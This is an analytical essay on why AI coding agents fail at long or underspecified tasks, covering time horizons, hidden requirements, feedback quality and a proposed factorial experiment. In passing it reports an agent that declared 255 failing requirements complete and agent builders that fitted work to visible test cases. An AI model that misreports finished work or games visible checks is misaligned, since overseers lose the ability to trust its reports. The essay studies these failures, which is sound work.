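A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail half the time on tasks of that length, so nobody could rely on it for them. If errors come at a constant rate per hour of human work, the model would succeed at a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/27). Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

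Real failures don't follow this constant rate. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures came from random errors over many steps, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant error rate in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. With a constant error rate, a model that succeeded at 97% of 3-minute tasks would succeed at only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of 30-minute tasks. Outside this range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so on longer tasks either length matters or something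 that usually increases with it does.

Human time is also a rough measure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

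Agents have done well on some very long jobs, such as porting Bun's half a million lines in 11 days, yet no model fully rebuilt even the shortest program in ProgramBench. Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and METR calls them cleaner than most paid work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured its agents on its own researchers' tasks. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours.

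The gap looks even wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a separate index of model ability. Some employee requests may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were impossible at every length, no model could have an 80% horizon. Still, task length alone can't explain why success rates differ between equally long tasks.

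### Requirements nobody wrote down

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, on 101 assignments, each from a different real project. An agent gets only a brief handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) reports that the note averages about 200 words, the agent has eight hours, and the reference solution adds on average nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

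GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour and fully completed 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one assignment.

Agents often failed to find out what their colleagues knew. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent them an average of zero messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of these requirements. One reason was that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

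But missing information doesn't explain most of the unfinished assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments.

This is surprising under a rough model in which an assignment consists of k equally hard, independent parts. If the agent has a 63% chance of getting each part right and an 8% chance of getting them all right, k is about 5.5. Raising the chance per part to 79% should then raise full success to about 28%, or 28 assignments. Since the number of full successes stayed at eight, most assignments probably contain something that the agent gets wrong even when it knows what to build.

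The records of Opus 5.5's work also suggest this. When the researchers could trace a failed test to a requirement, the agent already knew that requirement 56% of the time. The agent also reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them failed their tests, and it had no reason to keep looking for mistakes in work it had wrongly judged complete.

Withholding requirements had a clearer effect in another experiment. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) keeps the original tests for a set of coding tasks but changes how the agent gets its instructions. A simulated user starts with an incomplete request, reveals the rest gradually, and criticises the work along the way. This roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. SWE-CoWork may not have shown such an effect on full completion because its completion rates were already close to zero.

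Even in SWE-INTERACT, some of the loss came from other problems. Agents forgot requirements and broke working code as feedback accumulated, which could probably have happened in any long conversation. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which uses real freelance jobs, found that letting agents ask questions recovered only part of the loss from incomplete requirements.

Hidden requirements also occur in benchmarks that are supposed to be fully specified. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose developers wrote and reviewed the prompts. In 29 of its 113 tasks, the prompt left out at least one requirement that most otherwise successful models missed. Researchers who compare familiar tasks with new ones could therefore mistake a difference in how well the prompts describe the tasks for an effect of novelty.

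Staff engineers are senior engineers who often have to decide for themselves what a request requires. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 such tasks, with requests as short as "Make this faster". A hidden list sets out what a good answer must do. More than half of the decisive items concern something other than whether the code works, such as noticing a risk or reporting honestly what the agent checked.

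Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%. These figures don't measure how often models fail at ordinary work, because each task began with a case in which a leading model had failed. Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Fable 5.1, so scores on such work can rise quickly from one version to the next.

The sudo L7 tasks could help show whether familiarity with the code matters, since 38 come from private codebases and 22 from open-source projects, but the public leaderboard gives only one overall score per model. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), Fable 5.1 scored 38.8% on ten tasks from private codebases. Without comparable tasks from public code, this result is little evidence of whether unfamiliar code caused the failures.

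Models also fall short outside programming. Epoch AI tried leading models on real office tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Office work is among the most familiar kinds of work, so novelty is unlikely to explain these failures.

### Learning from feedback

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, a paper from February, argues that the feedback available in a task limits what models can learn, more than their size or training method does. Code is favourable in three ways. Its grammar is strict, an error message often points to a particular line, and small pieces of code mean much the same thing wherever programmers use them. Zhao ranks tasks by the quality of their feedback:

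| Level | Feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that could distinguish right from wrong | A measure that people have completely gamed |
| 1 | The target changes in response to learning | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Useful but noisy | Spam detection |
| 3 | Can reveal errors but never confirm correctness | Program testing |
| 4 | Immediate and certain | Compilation, formal proof checking |

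Zhao predicts steady improvement with scale at level 4 and none at level 0. At level 3, a model can improve, but nobody can be sure it has reached the right answer.

A model learns slowly from pass or fail marks because each mark carries little information. A mark carries at most one bit, which happens when success and failure are equally likely. If a model succeeds only 1% of the time, a mark carries about 0.08 bits on average. By contrast, a model that trains on an existing program gets a correction at every token.

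But next-token training also corrects the model at every token of ordinary prose, so these corrections can't explain why code would be special. The compiler's strict rules might explain it, but if they were enough, models should write Cangjie about as well as Python, since both languages have precise rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 45% of simple Cangjie problems from memory, so good feedback apparently can't replace examples in the training data.

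Translation is another exception, because it has no dependable verifier, yet leading models match professional translators between many widely used languages. A vast supply of examples seems to be enough for translation. Zhao's levels work better as an account of how models improve once examples run out.

Feedback can also help while a model is working on a task. Qwen3-Max solved far fewer Cangjie problems when Shen and colleagues took away its ability to run code. The problems, the language and the model's training stayed the same, so the missing feedback must have caused the drop. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded when it had a benchmark score and failed on open-ended research questions, which also suggests that feedback helps, though those tasks differed in many other ways.

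METR has found that models have weaknesses in work that is hard to check. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models have improved at designing evaluations despite the lack of an automatic check. The newest models' evaluations, including Opus 5.5's, were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

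A verifier doesn't guarantee success either. In InnovationEval, agents had a score to guide them and still failed to find a method as good as the one people had published. A verifier that covers too little can also mislead an agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, then tested those agents on unseen cases. The builders tended to fit their work to the cases they could see, and the best builder averaged only 19.1 when building an agent from scratch.

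### Open problems and ordinary assignments

The results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the claim that novelty causes the failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and had already helped to solve long-open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model completed 8 of 101 assignments in SWE-CoWork, which involve adding features to existing programs, one of the most common jobs in software. If novelty were the main obstacle, the model should have done better on these assignments than on the mathematics.

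Success rates make the contrast less striking. OpenAI's unreleased model solved fewer than 10% of the open problems it was given, about the same as Astra's 8% in SWE-CoWork. People remember the famous problems a model solved but seldom hear about its failed attempts. OpenAI probably also used far more computing power on each problem than an agent can use in eight hours.

The contrast is still large when measured against human performance. Specialists had failed to solve many of those problems for decades, while software teams regularly complete assignments like the ones in SWE-CoWork. But writing 3,000 lines across 60 files would take most engineers weeks, so a person given the same eight hours might also complete very few assignments.

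A defender of the novelty account could reply that the open problems weren't very new, because most of the proofs combine known techniques in unexpected ways. That may be true, but much unfamiliar software also combines known parts, so the defender would have to say in advance which combinations count as new.

Verifiers and complete requirements explain the contrast between mathematics and software more easily than novelty does. A mathematical problem usually states everything that a solution must satisfy, and a proof checker can confirm the result. In SWE-CoWork, the requirements are incomplete at first and hidden tests decide the score. Length explains little of the contrast, since some of the proofs are very long. But mathematics and software also differ in other ways, including how much training models have had in each, so a fair test needs tasks that differ only in the suspected cause.

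### A matched experiment

The experiment could start with a set of ordinary applications, such as a booking system for a clinic. Researchers would write each application in several versions that differ in four ways:

| Cause | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Uses a popular web framework | Uses a framework with the same features but an unusual structure, written for the experiment |
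| Verifier | The agent can run a test suite | The agent has no tests |
| Length | One hour of skilled human work | Eight hours |
| Hidden requirements | The specification is complete | A simulated client holds five of the requirements and answers questions |

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The same kind of held-out tests would grade all of them, including those where the agent has no tests of its own.

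The unfamiliar framework is the hardest part to design. It should connect familiar parts in an unusual way, as nanochat did. Changing the names in a popular framework wouldn't be enough, because models can easily attach new names to operations they know. Agents would get full documentation for both frameworks, so missing reference material couldn't explain a gap in performance.

The new framework might also be harder to use for reasons unrelated to familiarity. To find out, the researchers could recruit engineers who have used neither framework, give them the same documentation and time them on both. If the engineers took longer with the new one, the researchers would simplify it until the times were about equal.

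The new material must date from after the models' training, and nobody should publish it before the experiment. New code often copies old code, so a recent date isn't enough. The researchers could also give each model part of a file and check whether it reproduces the rest more accurately than it does for freshly rewritten code. MirrorCode's memorisation screen has a similar purpose, but such screens may miss a memorised design. For models with public training data, researchers could search the data and count similar systems. They would publish whether they classify each task as familiar or new before running any model.

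All versions of the same length would have the same budget of tokens, time and money. Since agents often stop early, the researchers should also record how much of the budget each agent used. Engineers would attempt a sample from every combination under the same conditions, because people also do worse without tests or complete requirements. Comparing the results would test whether unfamiliarity hurts models more than people.

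### Separating the effects

A logistic model could estimate each effect from the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁N + b₂U + b₃L + b₄H + b₅NU + d

p is the chance of success. N is 1 for the new framework and 0 for the familiar one. Similarly, U is 1 when there are no tests, L is 1 for the longer job, and H is 1 when there are hidden requirements; each is 0 otherwise. d is the difficulty of the application, which all its versions share. A negative b₁ means models do worse with the new framework, other things being equal.

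The term b₅NU is the interaction between novelty and the lack of tests. It is zero unless both are present, so b₅ measures how much worse the combination is than expected from the separate effects. The researchers could add similar terms for other pairs, such as length and the lack of tests.

For example, suppose agents succeed on 90% of familiar tasks when they have tests. Making the tasks new or removing the tests alone lowers this to 80%, which reduces the log-odds by about 0.81, from 2.20 to 1.39. If the effects add up, both changes together should lower the log-odds to 0.58, a success rate of 64%. If the agents succeed only 40% of the time with both changes, b₅ is about −0.98, which would mean that novelty does far more harm without tests.

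The researchers would fit the same statistical model to the engineers' results. If b₁ were equally negative for engineers and language models, the new framework would just be harder to use. The results would support the new-systems claim only if b₁ were clearly more negative for language models.

### The number of tasks

Suppose familiarity makes the difference between 80% and 60% success. A common standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance of detecting one of the expected size. The number of tasks needed in each of the two arms is then

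n = [1.96√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The average success rate is 0.7. The result is slightly over 81, so each arm needs 82 tasks.

The design uses tasks efficiently because every task contributes to all four comparisons. With 11 tasks in each of the 16 combinations, there would be 176 tasks in total and 88 in each arm of every comparison. An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting an interaction of 20 percentage points would take about 160 tasks for each of the four combinations of familiarity and tests, or 640 in total.

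Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for more tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds at a third of them, always fails at a third, and succeeds half the time at the rest, much as GPT-5 did. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is two-thirds, so three attempts at one task give about as much information as single attempts at 3 / (1 + 2 × 2/3) ≈ 1.3 separate tasks. Comparing versions of the same application helps more than repeating tasks, because the versions' shared difficulty cancels out.

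The human baseline would probably be the main expense. If half of 640 tasks took one hour and half took eight, a single human attempt at each would take 2,880 hours, or about a year and a half of one engineer's working time. Having people attempt only a sample of the tasks would cost less but make the comparison less precise.

Finding no significant difference would not by itself refute the novelty account. With 82 tasks in each arm and success rates around 60% to 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so agents could do 10 points worse on new systems without the difference being statistically significant. With 320 tasks in each arm, the margin would fall to about 7 points, small enough to rule out a large effect.

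### What each result would mean

The experiment directly tests only the new-systems claim. Testing the effect of frequency requires several levels of familiarity, to show whether success falls steadily as examples become rarer. For instance, researchers could test models on the same programs in languages that people find equally hard but that occur at different rates in public code. The languages need to be practical, because in the esoteric languages awkwardness mattered more than rarity.

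The abstraction claim needs a separate test. Researchers could give models and engineers a set of related programs and ask each to design a shared library. They would score each library by how much it shortens other programs that its designer never saw. Specialists who don't know who designed each library would then judge whether the best ones contain anything unprecedented.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
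|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Success falls steadily as a language gets rarer | Equal success in common and rare languages, on tasks hard enough for models to fail some |
| New systems | Models lose clearly more than people on new systems, even with tests and complete requirements | Models and people lose about the same, with a narrow margin of error |
| Abstractions | People design useful libraries with no precedent, and models given the same chance don't | A model designs one without a person suggesting the idea |

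The library test would also distinguish between Lattner's two reasons for doubting that models can invent abstractions. Giving models a score should help them much more if the obstacle is the lack of a test than if it is the other reason.

If the basic effect b₁ were close to zero and the interaction b₅ strongly negative, novelty would matter mainly when nothing reveals the agent's mistakes. An engineer could then get good results on a new system by building tests first. If b₁ were strongly negative even with tests and complete requirements, better tests would not be enough, and novelty itself would be the most likely cause of the failures.

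No existing benchmark tests all four causes in combination. SWE-INTERACT comes closest, because it changes how the agent learns the requirements while keeping the tasks and the final tests the same. The Cangjie study similarly varied feedback, but only in an unfamiliar language. The harder version of MirrorCode uses both Go and Ada, which allows a comparison between a more familiar and a less familiar language while the behaviour to reproduce stays the same. A good first step would be to write unfamiliar counterparts for the SWE-INTERACT tasks and run each one with and without visible tests.
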